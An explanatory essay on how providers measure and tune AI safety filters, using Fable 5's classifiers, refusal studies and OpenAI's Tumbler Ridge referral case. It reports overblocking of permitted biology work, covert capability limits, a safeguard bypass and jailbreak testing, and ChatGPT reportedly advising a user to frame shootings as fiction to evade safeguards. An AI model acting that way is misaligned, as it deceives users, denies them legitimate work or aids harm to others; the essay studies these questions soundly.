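Here x is a prompt from the fixed set and g_t(x) is the outcome under version t, such as an answer or a refusal. D is the share of prompts whose outcome changes. Suppose both versions refuse 100 of 1,000 prompts, but 30 switch from refusal to answer and another 30 switch the other way. The refusal rate is 10% for both versions, while D is 6%. *RADE* also recommends testing on fresh prompts, which matters because an old set contains none of the abusers' newer tricks.

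D needs a baseline, because even an unchanged model can give different answers to the same prompt. Chen and colleagues found that 27% of GPT-3.5's answers to an opinion survey changed between March and June. When they ran each version twice, 2.8% of the March version's answers changed and 7.0% of the June version's did, so most of the 27% came from a change in the model.

Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, calls such a comparison of a model with itself a null test and adds other checks. One is to deliberately cause drift of a known strength and see whether the test detects it. Another is to state how large a change the test could have missed when it finds nothing. Rephrasing a question adds less evidence than it seems to, so Kaplan treats 180 prompts made from 30 questions as 30 independent items.

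Kaplan fine-tuned two small open models on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. In a preliminary run, an overall score across seven traits did not change, although the scores for some individual traits did. One of the models can reason before it answers. With reasoning on, its answers looked normal even when three-quarters of the training advice was harmful, and changed only at 90%. With reasoning off, its answers shifted steadily as the harmful share grew. A provider that replays its prompts at only one reasoning setting could therefore miss drift that users encounter at another. Kaplan caused this drift deliberately in small models, so ordinary updates to large commercial models may have different effects.

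The choice of prompts matters as much as the number of runs. Flags are so rare that a random set of ordinary requests would trigger hardly any, so the set needs many borderline requests, such as the student's chapter on viruses. Such a set can show that a filter has become stricter, but not how much the flag rate in live traffic should rise.

### When the version name stays the same

Some model names refer to different versions over time, which makes replays harder to interpret. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) compared tests of ChatGPT-5 run under the same API name in mid-August and early October 2025. In August, negative behaviours were about ten times as common as positive ones, and by October the ratio had roughly reversed. Another project had run the August tests, so differences in procedure could have contributed. But GPT-4o gave similar results both times, which makes a change in ChatGPT-5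 the better explanation.

Outsiders can sometimes detect changes that a provider doesn't announce. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) monitored 189 endpoints, the addresses through which providers offer models, for more than four months. Every hour, the team sent each endpoint the letter "x" and requested a single token in reply, along with the probabilities the model had assigned to its most likely tokens. These probabilities fluctuate a little even when the model hasn't changed, so the team reported a change only when the measured shift was at least 12 standard deviations above the recent average. It found 37 suspected changes, none of them on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. When the team asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, two declined to give details and two didn't reply.

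The method can't distinguish a retrained model from new hardware, and a shift in probabilities doesn't mean that the model's refusals have changed. It could still be useful alongside replayed prompts. A classifier outside the model shouldn't normally affect these probabilities, so if they stay steady while replayed prompts are blocked more often, the classifier is the more likely cause. However, only 23% of the endpoints that the team could reach on OpenRouter, a large gateway to models, returned probabilities.

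A single odd result is weak evidence of a hidden change. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) describes a database function from Claude Sonnet 4 that passed every test one day and failed one the next day. The paper suggests a silent change in infrastructure, but without repeated runs, ordinary randomness explains the failure just as well.

Logs should also record which model answered each request. According to *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, OpenAI was sending some flagged requests to a different model before it had added notices to all its coding tools. Users who received no notice could easily have thought the model itself had got worse.

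### Old and new filters on the same requests

When a provider changes a filter, the cleanest test is to run the old and new versions on the same live requests while only one acts on them. The mix of users can't explain any difference in results, because both versions process the same traffic. The inactive filter runs in shadow mode, as Anthropic's two-stage classifier did in its trial. Pal and colleagues describe the same practice at Uber.

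Fable 5 shows why such a comparison is useful. Anthropic released the model on June 9, 2026 and suspended it on June 12, after the US government imposed export controls. The government had learned that Amazon researchers could bypass the model's safeguards and have it identify software vulnerabilities. When Anthropic restored access on July 1, it added a classifier that blocks this technique in more than 99% of cases. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) acknowledges that the classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Opus 4.8 answers the flagged requests instead, so a programmer who gets a weaker answer might well blame Fable 5.

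We therefore know what caused the extra flags, but not how many there were, because Anthropic published no rates from before and after the change. Simply comparing June with July wouldn't reveal the number either, because the June figures would cover only about three days of launch traffic, and the rules may have changed even in that time. Goldman (2026) reported on June 10, in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, that the company had abandoned a policy of secretly limiting the model's use for AI research. A hidden limit doesn't appear as a block in a customer's log, so replacing it with a visible block raises the count even if no more requests are limited.

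The users had probably also changed by July. Forrester reported that, at launch, Fable 5 was free on most paid plans until June 22. After its return, those plans included it for up to half of their weekly usage limits until July 7, after which users had to pay for it with credits. Customers of the cloud hosts got it back later than Anthropic's direct customers. Anthropic also invited security researchers to look for jailbreaks and report them, which probably led to more requests that triggered the new classifier.

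Running both classifiers on July's traffic would separate these effects. The figures below are invented and show flags per million coding requests.

| | June requests | July requests |
|---|---|---|
| Old classifier | 2,800 | 3,200 |
| New classifier | Not run | 4,800 |

The published rate would rise by 2,000 flags per million. The old classifier would have produced 400 of these extra flags anyway because the requests had changed, and the new classifier accounts for the other 1,600. To calculate this, Anthropic would need June's totals and a copy of the old classifier that kept running in shadow mode after July 1, but not the text of any June conversation.

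The figures should also stay separate for each category of harm. In August, Anthropic loosened Fable 5's biology classifier, which cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in Anthropic's tests. A single total for the summer would therefore combine two changes in opposite directions.

A shadow test is most reliable in the first days after a change. Later, the new classifier starts to affect the requests users send. Some programmers will reword or retry a blocked request, and others will send their debugging straight to Opus 4.8. The old classifier is then running on traffic that the new one has helped to shape, so its count no longer shows what would have happened without the change.

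## Using records to find rules that are too strict or too loose

A shadow test shows how many more requests a new filter would stop than the old one, but not whether stopping them would be right. That depends on how likely the requests are to be harmful, and on how bad it would be to block a harmless request or allow a harmful one.

### Choosing a threshold

Suppose a request has a chance p of being harmful. If the provider blocks it, the expected cost is (1 − p) times the cost of a false block. If the provider answers it, the expected cost is p times the cost of a miss. Blocking is the better choice when

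p > cost of a false block / (cost of a false block + cost of a miss)

If missing a harmful request is 999 times as bad as blocking a harmless one, a provider should block any request with more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of harm. That includes requests with a 1% chance of harm, even though 99 out of 100 of them are harmless. A log full of false positives therefore doesn't prove that a rule is too strict. Better evidence would be a type of request that the filter blocks even though fewer than 1 in 1,000 are harmful. To show that with reasonable confidence, reviewers would have to read roughly 3,000 blocked requests of that type and find no harmful ones.

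The invented record of the student's request seems to use a far higher threshold. It blocks at a score of 1.2, which means a 77% chance of harm if the score is read as log-odds. But a classifier's scores usually reflect the mix of examples in its training data. If half of those examples were harmful and only 1 in 10,000 live requests is, a score of 1.2 means the real chance of harm is about 0.03%. A provider using that threshold is treating a miss as about 3,000 times as bad as a false block, even if no one chose that ratio.

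The right threshold also depends on the product. With fallback, a wrongly blocked user still gets an answer, so a false block does less harm. If it does a tenth as much harm, the threshold falls from 0.1% to about 0.01%. The harm from a miss depends on how much the model could help an attacker. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that biology questions trigger a fallback on Fable 5 but not on Claude Opus 5, because Anthropic considers Opus 5 less dangerous in that area. So the same question can be above the threshold on one model and below it on another.

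Records can help estimate the chance of harm, but they don't measure how much worse a miss is than a false block. The provider has to make that judgement, and most of the people a serious miss would hurt have no say in it.

Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless, and calls them a *safety margin*. It made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. The margin reduces misses and also gives some protection against jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting past a model's safeguards. A jailbreak that gets slightly past the filter will often unlock only the harmless material in the margin. The formula leaves out this protection because it treats each request separately, while attackers keep adjusting their requests.

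### Fable 5's biology filter

Anthropic had long blocked a narrow set of requests related to biological weapons. When it launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it sent most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8 instead. It was worried about well-resourced groups seeking help with dangerous research, and its models had become better at real scientific work. In one test, models of this class did better than specialised protein models at predicting how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus shell used in gene therapy. The same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus.

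Anthropic expected many false positives but said that waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed the model by weeks or months. According to The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’*, the overblocking became a running joke, and some users reported that harmless requests had stopped their sessions mid-task.

Over the following weeks, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's "constitution", the written rules for what it allows and blocks. The new version describes harmless uses in detail, and experts inside and outside the company commented on it. Anthropic then used these rules to produce new training data, retrained the classifier, and checked that it still generally caught harmful research and dual-use research, which could be used for either medicine or weapons. On August 7, Anthropic announced that the update had reduced biology fallbacks by about 85% in its tests.

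Questions about symptoms, lab results and coursework should now mostly get through, while questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still trigger a fallback. The student's chapter on viruses is both coursework and virology, so it could get through or trigger a fallback.

A wrong block can come from a badly written rule or from a classifier that misapplies a good one. Anthropic changed both, so the 85% figure doesn't show which had caused more wrong blocks. It also doesn't show whether the new filter misses more harmful requests. Raising a classifier's threshold to reduce false positives usually lets more harm through, though a more accurate classifier can reduce them without doing so. Anthropic says the new classifier is better at telling harmless requests from dual-use ones, but it published no miss rate that would let outsiders check whether safety suffered.

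Anthropic could check this from its own records by running the new classifier on requests the old one blocked, then having reviewers read a sample of those the new one would allow. Suppose the old classifier blocked 10,000 biology requests a week and the new one blocks 1,500 of them. If allowing a harmful request is 999 times as bad as blocking a harmless one, the change is worthwhile as long as no more than eight of the 8,500 newly allowed requests are harmful.

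| Harmful requests among the 8,500 released | Cost of the misses, in false blocks | False blocks avoided | Worthwhile? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 8,500 | Yes |
| 3 | 2,997 | 8,497 | Yes |
| 9 | 8,991 | 8,491 | No |

A new rule can let some harm through and still be an improvement. Whether it is depends heavily on how much worse we assume a miss is than a false block. If a miss were 10,000 times as bad, a single miss would make the change a mistake.

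In August, Anthropic described the 85% as the fall in biology-related fallbacks "across our product surfaces". In September, its *Made with Fable 5.1* described it as the fall in blocks on harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. If professional requests were still falling back as before, both descriptions could be accurate only if elementary requests had made up nearly all the fallbacks. If they had made up 70%, an 85% fall among them would have reduced the total by only about 60%.

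Professional biologists saw much less improvement. LatchBio, which makes software for biologists, ran its full set of benchmarks on Fable 5.1 when the model came out on September 1. On one benchmark about developing treatments, the model answered only 7 of 100 tasks. It almost always refused work on pathogens, and it refused some analyses of human genomes, such as how genetic variants affect a patient's response to drugs. It never refused questions about model organisms such as zebrafish and mice.

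LatchBio considers the risk of some of these refused tasks unclear. But Anthropic says it blocks professional biology and drug development, so many of the refusals may follow the rule. A biologist who disagrees with those refusals is objecting to the rule, so retraining the classifier to follow it more accurately wouldn't help.

Other results are harder to defend as policy. On one benchmark, Fable 5.1 refused 49.3% of the time when LatchBio ran it through a program called Pi, but 16.8% of the time through Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code. The tasks were the same, so the difference probably came from the surrounding instructions or the way each program presented the data. Outside the biosecurity tests, most refusals came after the model had started work, and in 40% of those cases it had opened a common type of file for storing biological data. A provider could look for such patterns in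 its own logs for clues to which part of the input set off the classifier.

### Sessions, tasks and topics

At launch, Anthropic said that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Artificial Analysis, which tests AI models, recorded fallbacks on about 8% of the tasks in its Intelligence Index, mostly science questions, and a rate of 2% on a test of office work (*Claude Fable 5*, 2026). Vals AI, which also tests models, reported a high refusal rate on biology and cybersecurity questions in its own *Claude Fable 5* (2026), and *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, in the newsletter The Batch, puts that rate at nearly 100%.

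| What the rate covers | Unit | Rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's users | Sessions | Under 5% | Anthropic |
| Office work | Tasks | 2% | Artificial Analysis |
| Intelligence Index | Tasks | About 8% | Artificial Analysis |
| Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions | Questions | 9% | Artificial Analysis |
| Agents' Last Exam, long tasks for AI agents | Tasks | About 35% | The Batch |
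| Biology and cybersecurity | Questions | Nearly 100% | The Batch |

All of these figures can be true. A filter that blocks every biology and cybersecurity request and nothing else would block 2% of the tasks in a test where 2% are about those topics, and 35% in a test where 35% are. So the results may differ more because the tests covered different subjects than because the filter worked differently. Most of Anthropic's users probably don't ask about biology or cybersecurity very often, so the filter can have a low average block rate for them even if almost every such question triggers it.

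Like a count of flagged users, a per-session rate rises with the number of requests. If a filter flags 1 request in 500 at random, about 4% of sessions with 20 requests will include at least one flag, compared with about 63% of agent sessions with 500 requests. A session with ten fallbacks also counts the same as a session with one.

An average over many subjects can hide a serious problem in one of them. Vals AI published one set of scores in which Opus 4.8 answered the questions Fable 5 refused, and another in which every refusal counted as a failure. Fable 5's overall score was almost the same in both, at 75.14% and 74.92%. But on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, it fell from 93% to 56%, and from second place to 94th. Someone choosing a model for a biology department would learn far more from the refusal rate for biology than from the average across all sessions.

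Other published rates use different units. Fortune (2026) reported Anthropic's estimate that its limits on using Fable 5 to develop advanced AI would affect roughly 0.03% of traffic. For Fable 5.1, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that fallback models wrote about 4% of the output tokens on its index. This figure can't be compared directly with the 8% for Fable 5, which is a share of tasks, because longer answers count for more in a share of tokens.

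### What a refusal does to the conversation

To choose a threshold, a provider also needs to know roughly how much harm a false block does. Kireyev estimated one part of that harm, how much less likely users are to continue a conversation after a refusal. People who send risky prompts tend to leave sooner anyway, so simply comparing refused users with everyone else would overstate the effect. With Koala-13b, an early open model, refused users were 21 percentage points less likely to continue, but the difference was only 3 points after Kireyev accounted for what they had asked.

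The method relies on the randomness that can make a model refuse a prompt one time and answer it the next. In one log of GPT-4 Turbo conversations, the model refused the same request for a story in which a film character hypnotises her cousin nine times and answered it once. If refusals are random, a difference between what users do after a refusal and what they do after an answer is probably an effect of the refusal.

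Kireyev used two public collections of conversations, LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat, and selected those whose first message had at least a slight risk score from OpenAI's moderation tool. A language model labelled each first answer as a refusal or not. The outcome was whether the user sent another message. Kireyev then estimated

τ = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | T = 1]

Here T = 1 means the model refused, and E means an average over the refused conversations. Y(1) is 1 if the user continues after a refusal and 0 if not, and Y(0) is the same for an answer. Nobody can observe Y(0) for a refused user, so a statistical model predicts it from the prompt's content and risk score. For one refused user in the hypnotism example, the predicted chance of continuing after an answer was 29%. The user left, so this conversation contributes 0 − 0.29 = −0.29 before adjustments. Kireyev corrected errors in these predictions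 using the answered conversations, giving more weight to conversations that resembled refused ones.

The study covered 19 combinations of model and log, 13 of which had enough data for a precise estimate. The table shows the seven in which refusals clearly reduced the chance that users continued, and the one in which the estimate was positive and sizable but not statistically significant.

| Model | Type of log | Effect in percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
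|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Risky prompts | −17.4 | −28.3 to −6.5 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, November 2023 | Risky prompts | −13.4 | −19.7 to −7.1 |
| Vicuna-33b | General | −11.9 | −16.0 to −7.7 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, January 2024 | Risky prompts | −9.8 | −14.8 to −4.9 |
| GPT-4o | General | −7.6 | −12.6 to −2.7 |
| Vicuna-13b | General | −7.1 | −12.7 to −1.4 |
| GPT-4o | Risky prompts | −2.9 | −4.4 to −1.5 |
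| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Risky prompts | +8.2 | −5.9 to +22.2 |

The other five estimates ranged from −4.9 to +0.3 points, and none was statistically distinguishable from zero. Kireyev points out that the effect shrank across the three GPT-4 releases and that GPT-4o's refusals had a larger negative effect in general traffic than among risky prompts. Both patterns are plausible, but the intervals overlap and either could be due to chance.

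The main assumption is that refusals are random among prompts matched for content and risk. This would fail if, for example, signs of a jailbreak that Kireyev's measures missed made a model more likely to refuse, and people who write jailbreaks were also more persistent. In six of the 13 combinations, a hidden factor would have to more than triple the odds of refusal to overturn the result. The results for the other seven are less secure. The method also assumes that one conversation doesn't affect another, and it treats all refusals alike, whether curt or apologetic.

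The method also requires similar prompts that sometimes get an answer. Llama-2-13b-chat refused 68% of risky prompts, and its refusals were often so predictable that Kireyev could not measure the effect precisely. The method would have had the same problem with Fable 5's launch filter, which blocked almost every biology question.

The conversations are all in English and come from free research platforms with many enthusiasts and testers. LMSYS-Chat-1M has no dates or user identifiers, so Kireyev could not check how much repeat users affected its results. The two automated judges that labelled refusals agreed on 89% of first answers. The conversations date from 2023 to mid-2025, before Fable 5's fallbacks existed. A user who gets a weaker answer from a fallback may be less likely to leave than one who gets no answer, so these percentages shouldn't be applied to Fable 5.

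### Why unhappy users don't settle the question

A refusal that stops a poisoner and one that frustrates a student can both end a conversation, so counting lost users doesn't show which refusals were right. Kireyev warns that a company could misuse the method to keep users engaged by refusing fewer harmful requests.

Continued use after a refusal isn't a sign of approval either, since most of the apparent gain in engagement came from people trying to get past the refusal. Kireyev had a language model classify what users wrote next. Of the non-empty messages, 58% repeated or rephrased the refused request, and another 20% tried a jailbreak or similar pressure. In the GPT-3.5 Turbo log, 41% of the messages after a refusal were empty. An empty message prompts the model to generate another response, and in a spot check that response often contained the content it had just refused. When Kireyev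 compared only different users with one another, the estimated gain for that log fell from +8.2 to +1.9 points.

Complaints are similarly weak evidence that a rule is too strict. Suppose a filter blocks 1,000 requests, of which 10 are harmful, and 2% of blocked users complain. Almost all of the roughly 20 complaints will come from people who meant no harm. But if the threshold for blocking is a 0.1% chance of harm, it was still correct to block these requests, which had a 1% chance.

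Users can also only complain about limits they know about. While Fable 5's limits on AI development were still hidden, someone who got a deliberately weakened answer had nothing specific to report. The outcry began when people read about the policy in Anthropic's documentation for the model. Anthropic apologised for hiding the limits but kept them, and warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers. The complaints changed how Anthropic applied the rule but didn't settle whether it was justified. Willison welcomed the change but thought it would be much better to drop this category of refusal entirely.

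Harmful requests that the rules fail to catch produce hardly any complaints. An attacker who gets help has no reason to report it, and the victim may never learn that a chatbot was involved. A company that mainly responds to complaints will therefore tend to loosen its rules.

Complaints are more useful for deciding what to review. Anthropic asks users to report wrong blocks and says these reports help it narrow its safeguards. It also uses the text it retains for 30 days to identify false positives. If many complaints concern lab results, for example, a team can sample from all blocked requests on that topic, including those nobody complained about, and estimate how many were harmful.

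### Finding rules that are too loose

A provider can find misses by sampling unflagged conversations or paying people to attack its filters. Before releasing Fable 5, Anthropic ran a bug bounty, paying outsiders for flaws they found. In more than 1,000 hours of testing, nobody found a *universal jailbreak*, a technique that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour. The UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test. Another outside tester sent single harmful hacking requests, some using 30 publicly known jailbreaks, and Fable 5 complied with none of them.

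These results are encouraging, but a test with known tricks provides little evidence about new ones, such as the one Amazon researchers used to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities.

A rule can be bypassed without being dangerously loose. Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5. In one case, Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, but so could every model Anthropic tested. An attacker would therefore have gained little from the bypass. Anthropic has an interest in describing the incident as minor, but comparing Fable 5 with other models is the right kind of evidence, because the harm from a miss depends on what an attacker couldn't easily get elsewhere.

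Besides adding its stricter cybersecurity classifier, Anthropic began drafting a scale for rating jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The proposed scale considers

- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many different offensive tasks it works for
- how little effort it takes to turn into an attack
- how easily other people could find it.

A jailbreak that scores high on all four is much stronger evidence that a rule needs tightening than the number of bypasses people report.

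By September, Anthropic had changed the rule. Fable 5.1 may now look for software vulnerabilities but not write exploits for them, so much of what counted as a bypass in June is now allowed. Anthropic says Claude Code users can expect about 60% fewer interventions per session from its cybersecurity filters. Elsewhere in the same announcement, it describes the change as 60% fewer false positives. The two aren't quite the same, because blocking a search for vulnerabilities was correct under the old rule. Some of the improvement therefore comes from changing which blocks count as mistakes.

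The filters still affected ordinary tests. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that 23 of 267 tasks on a command-line benchmark needed a fallback model, and that refusals remained frequent on tasks close to biology or cybersecurity.

### Verified access

When harmless and harmful requests look the same, improving the classifier has limited benefit. *Verified-access programmes* use information about the customer instead. The provider checks an organisation's identity and work, then gives it a model with looser filters.

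The threshold formula shows why telling groups of users apart can help. Suppose 0.2% of virology requests from unknown users are harmful, but only 0.005% of those from verified laboratories. If each group sends half of the requests, the overall share is about 0.1%, just above the threshold in the earlier example. A provider that can't tell the groups apart should therefore block all of these requests, while one that can should block only those from unknown users.

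Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program and Cyber Verification Program offer Claude Mythos, which is the same underlying model as Fable but with filters suited to professional work in these fields. Liu's *Anthropic Trusted Access For Claude Mythos 5.1 & Fable 5.1* says OpenAI has a similar programme called Trusted Access for Cyber.

These programmes opened slowly. In June, Anthropic said that some biomedical researchers would get access within weeks. In August, it announced that it had enrolled its first participants, but most biologists and chemists still had to use the weaker Opus models. At the start of September, Mythos 5.1 was available only to certain US organisations. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says that both programmes have recently expanded and invites organisations to apply. An independent researcher or a student may still find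 it hard to qualify, even if their work is harmless.

Verifying a customer's identity also doesn't show what each request from its account is for. An employee could misuse the access, or someone could steal the organisation's credentials. In the virology example, answering the laboratories would stop being worthwhile if more than 1 in 1,000 of their requests came from such people. The provider therefore has to keep monitoring verified accounts, but the records it needs aren't always available. Mythos normally requires 30 days of data retention, but *Claude Mythos 5.2* says that eligible customers in the cyber programme who already have zero data retention can keep that arrangement until Anthropic's new system for customer-held records is ready. Anthropic has loosened its filters for those customers without storing the text that would show whether their requests were legitimate.

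## When flagged conversations go to reviewers and the police

A badly set filter usually blocks a harmless question or lets through an answer it should have stopped. In a few flagged conversations, though, the user may be about to hurt someone, and the provider has to decide whether to refer the case to the police. In June 2025, OpenAI decided not to refer a user who killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, almost eight months later.

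### What OpenAI has confirmed

OpenAI gave its fullest explanation in a letter that O’Leary (2026), its vice president of global policy, sent to Canada's minister for AI. An automated system detected the account in June 2025 and passed it to human reviewers, who had to decide whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to tell the police. OpenAI found a violation and closed the account, but did not tell the police because it did not find what the letter calls "credible and imminent planning". The company confirmed to CP24 that staff had considered contacting the police (*ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy*).

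On February 10, 2026, the account's owner, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar, killed her mother and half-brother at home. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself. After her name became public, OpenAI discovered that she had used a second ChatGPT account, which its system for detecting banned users who return had missed. OpenAI told the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) about both accounts.

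According to CP24, the police had already dealt with her several times and had apprehended her more than once under mental health law. That spring, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the police to the banned account.

### What the lawsuits allege

Families of seven victims sued OpenAI and Altman in April. On September 2, another 30 people who had been at the school, including students, teachers and a principal, filed similar complaints (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*). They accuse OpenAI of failing to warn the police and of aiding and abetting the shooting.

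The plaintiffs say that OpenAI's investigators wanted to tell the RCMP. In the September complaints, they add that the global affairs team, which handles public relations and works under Chris Lehane, overruled the investigators. They make the claim about who decided "on information and belief", a legal phrase meaning that they believe it but don't know it first-hand. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved.

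| Question | OpenAI's account | The plaintiffs' allegation |
|---|---|---|
| What did the June 2025 review find? | A violation, but no credible and imminent planning | A credible threat of gun violence against real people |
| What did staff want to do? | They considered a referral and decided against it | The investigators recommended telling the RCMP |
| Who decided? | Lehane had no part, and the investigators report to Kwon | Lehane or someone under him, with Altman's approval |
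| When did OpenAI learn of the second account? | After the shooting | OpenAI should have prevented the harm that followed the first ban |

The two accounts of the review may not contradict each other. A threat can be credible without being imminent, so the investigators could have thought this user was dangerous while the company concluded that no attack was close. The company would have been right in a narrow sense, since the attack was months away. The investigators' notes from June 2025 would help establish what they recommended and why.

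In September, OpenAI filed dozens of motions to dismiss the cases, according to Weichel (2026) in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*. It argued that any legal action belonged in British Columbia, as Proctor (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks California court to dismiss lawsuits over Tumbler Ridge shooting*. The province's premier, David Eby, had already blamed OpenAI for the new suits, saying it had walked away from mediation, according to the Winnipeg Free Press article *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026).

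Later that month British Columbia filed its own suit in California. Its attorney general, Niki Sharma, said OpenAI had refused to give the province the shooter's chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*).

On December 3, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley rejected OpenAI's request to keep the conversations entirely sealed. CP24's *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that OpenAI had cited the RCMP's investigation, provincial privacy law and the US Stored Communications Act, which limits the disclosure of electronic messages. Corley pointed out that neither the RCMP nor the province had asked for secrecy. She set December 8 for the release of the amended complaints, with weapons guidance and references to other people removed. The two sides must still negotiate over the complete logs.

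On December 7, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the cases, arguing that it had no legal duty to warn the police. The court has not yet ruled on the request.

### A refusal count as a defence

In that motion, OpenAI uses its records of the shooter's conversations to defend ChatGPT. It counts over 1,800 refusals and over 500 suggestions that she seek professional help, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026), which relays TechCrunch's reporting. OpenAI also accuses the plaintiffs of quoting her conversations selectively.

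The count of 1,800 refused prompts is evidence that ChatGPT often did what OpenAI wanted, but we can't calculate a refusal rate without the total number of prompts. The count is also weak evidence about the answers ChatGPT did give, a few of which could have been dangerous. Mother Jones reported that ChatGPT praised an ammunition device the user had made and advised her to get past its safeguards by presenting shootings as fictional or hypothetical.

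The 1,800 refusals may also hurt OpenAI on whether it should have given a warning. If a user keeps asking for things the model has to refuse, the company has more reason to look at the account. But refusals don't necessarily alert anyone, so reviewers may have seen only a few of them.

OpenAI also says that the shooter disliked ChatGPT's updates in the fall of 2025 and wrote that she would use another AI model. Her use of ChatGPT then fell by more than 90%. This must have happened after the first ban, when OpenAI says it did not know she had returned. The drop could have looked like an improvement on a chart of flags. If she did switch, another company may hold the later conversations.

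### How the referral test changed

Before the shooting, OpenAI's website said the company "may" refer a case if reviewers found an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others. O'Leary's letter describes a more flexible test, which OpenAI developed with experts in mental health, behaviour and law enforcement. Reviewers can now identify a risk of imminent violence even if the user has not discussed the target, means and timing.

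Suppose one user writes that he will shoot a named colleague on Friday with a gun he has just bought. Another writes for weeks about shooting people at work, but doesn't say whom or when, or whether he has a gun. A reviewer who expected a target, a time and a weapon could easily dismiss the second user's messages as too vague. Under the revised test, the reviewer can give more weight to how those messages have changed over the weeks.

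OpenAI still formally requires the risk to be imminent and credible, but it has relaxed the evidence it expects. O'Leary says the company would refer the June 2025 account if it found the account today. The shooting was then almost eight months away, so reviewers must now either infer imminence from weaker signs or interpret "imminent" more loosely.

It is also easier to recognise a dangerous account after its owner has killed people. OpenAI could test its claim by giving reviewers a mix of old cases, including many in which nobody was hurt, without telling them the outcomes. It would then see whether they pick out the June 2025 account, and how many harmless users they would also report.

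The letter is vague about when the test changed. It says that OpenAI consulted the experts "several months ago", which probably means before the shooting. If the new criteria were also in use before the shooting, the June account may have qualified for a referral in time, but someone would have had to go back to it. The letter doesn't mention any review of old bans. Rechecking them whenever the test changes would take far less work than searching all past conversations, because reviewers have already identified the accounts.

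In April 2026, OpenAI published the steps that lead to a referral:

1. Automated systems flag a conversation or an account. Besides classifiers, OpenAI uses reasoning models, blocklists and hash-matching, which recognises copies of known files.
2. A trained reviewer reads the flagged material in context and can dismiss it, find a violation or escalate it.
3. Cases with signs of serious real-world harm get a deeper investigation, in which staff assess the overall risk using structured criteria. Only a limited number reach this stage.
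4. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases.
5. If the conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk to others, OpenAI notifies the police.

The April policy's "we notify" is firmer than the earlier "may". But OpenAI did not publish the structured criteria or say who makes the final decision, which is one of the main disputes in the lawsuits.

O'Leary also promised direct contacts with Canadian police, regular checks of the thresholds for automatically detecting violence, and better detection of people who return after a ban. The last would address a weakness in banning people without referring them to the police. After such a ban, the company can no longer monitor the account, nobody else learns of the danger, and the user can open another account.

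### More than 200 referrals

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*), or about 15 a week. It has about 1.2 billion weekly users, so it made roughly one referral for every 6 million of them over the quarter.

By comparison, at the world's average homicide rate, a population of 1.2 billion would have about 16,000 killings in three months. ChatGPT's users aren't a cross-section of the world, and most killers presumably don't discuss their plans with a chatbot, so we can't use this figure to work out how many referrals OpenAI should make. But with a figure that high, the 200 are unlikely to include every dangerous user.

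OpenAI did not say which countries or agencies received the referrals, how many led to arrests, or how the total compared with earlier quarters. If the number of referrals rises next quarter, the cause could be more dangerous users, better detection or a looser reading of "imminent". OpenAI has promised safety reports from 2027, which may or may not include the figures needed to tell these causes apart.

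OpenAI says its referrals help to disrupt violent plots, and it linked to two news stories. One concerns a 36-year-old farmer in the Brazilian state of Espírito Santo, whom police accuse of planning to kill his eight-year-old son, allegedly to avoid paying child support. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. Investigators say the man researched poisons and considered hiring a gunman, according to Jornal Pequeno's *Conversas com ChatGPT levam à prisão de pai suspeito* (2026).

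The police arrested him on June 19, according to Diário do Nordeste's *Homem é preso por planejar morte de filho para não pagar pensão* (2026), so this referral came before the third quarter and can't be one of the 200. Rijo reports that the man spent 54 days in custody. The authorities released him in mid-August but made him wear an electronic tag and ordered him to stay away from the boy. His lawyer says he is not guilty.

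The lawyer also objects that OpenAI handed over only the man's messages, without ChatGPT's replies. If that is true, investigators have an incomplete record. Someone writing a story with a chatbot, or answering its leading questions, may seem to be making a plan if investigators see only the user's messages. The replies could also strengthen the case against a user, for example by showing that the chatbot refused and the user kept insisting.

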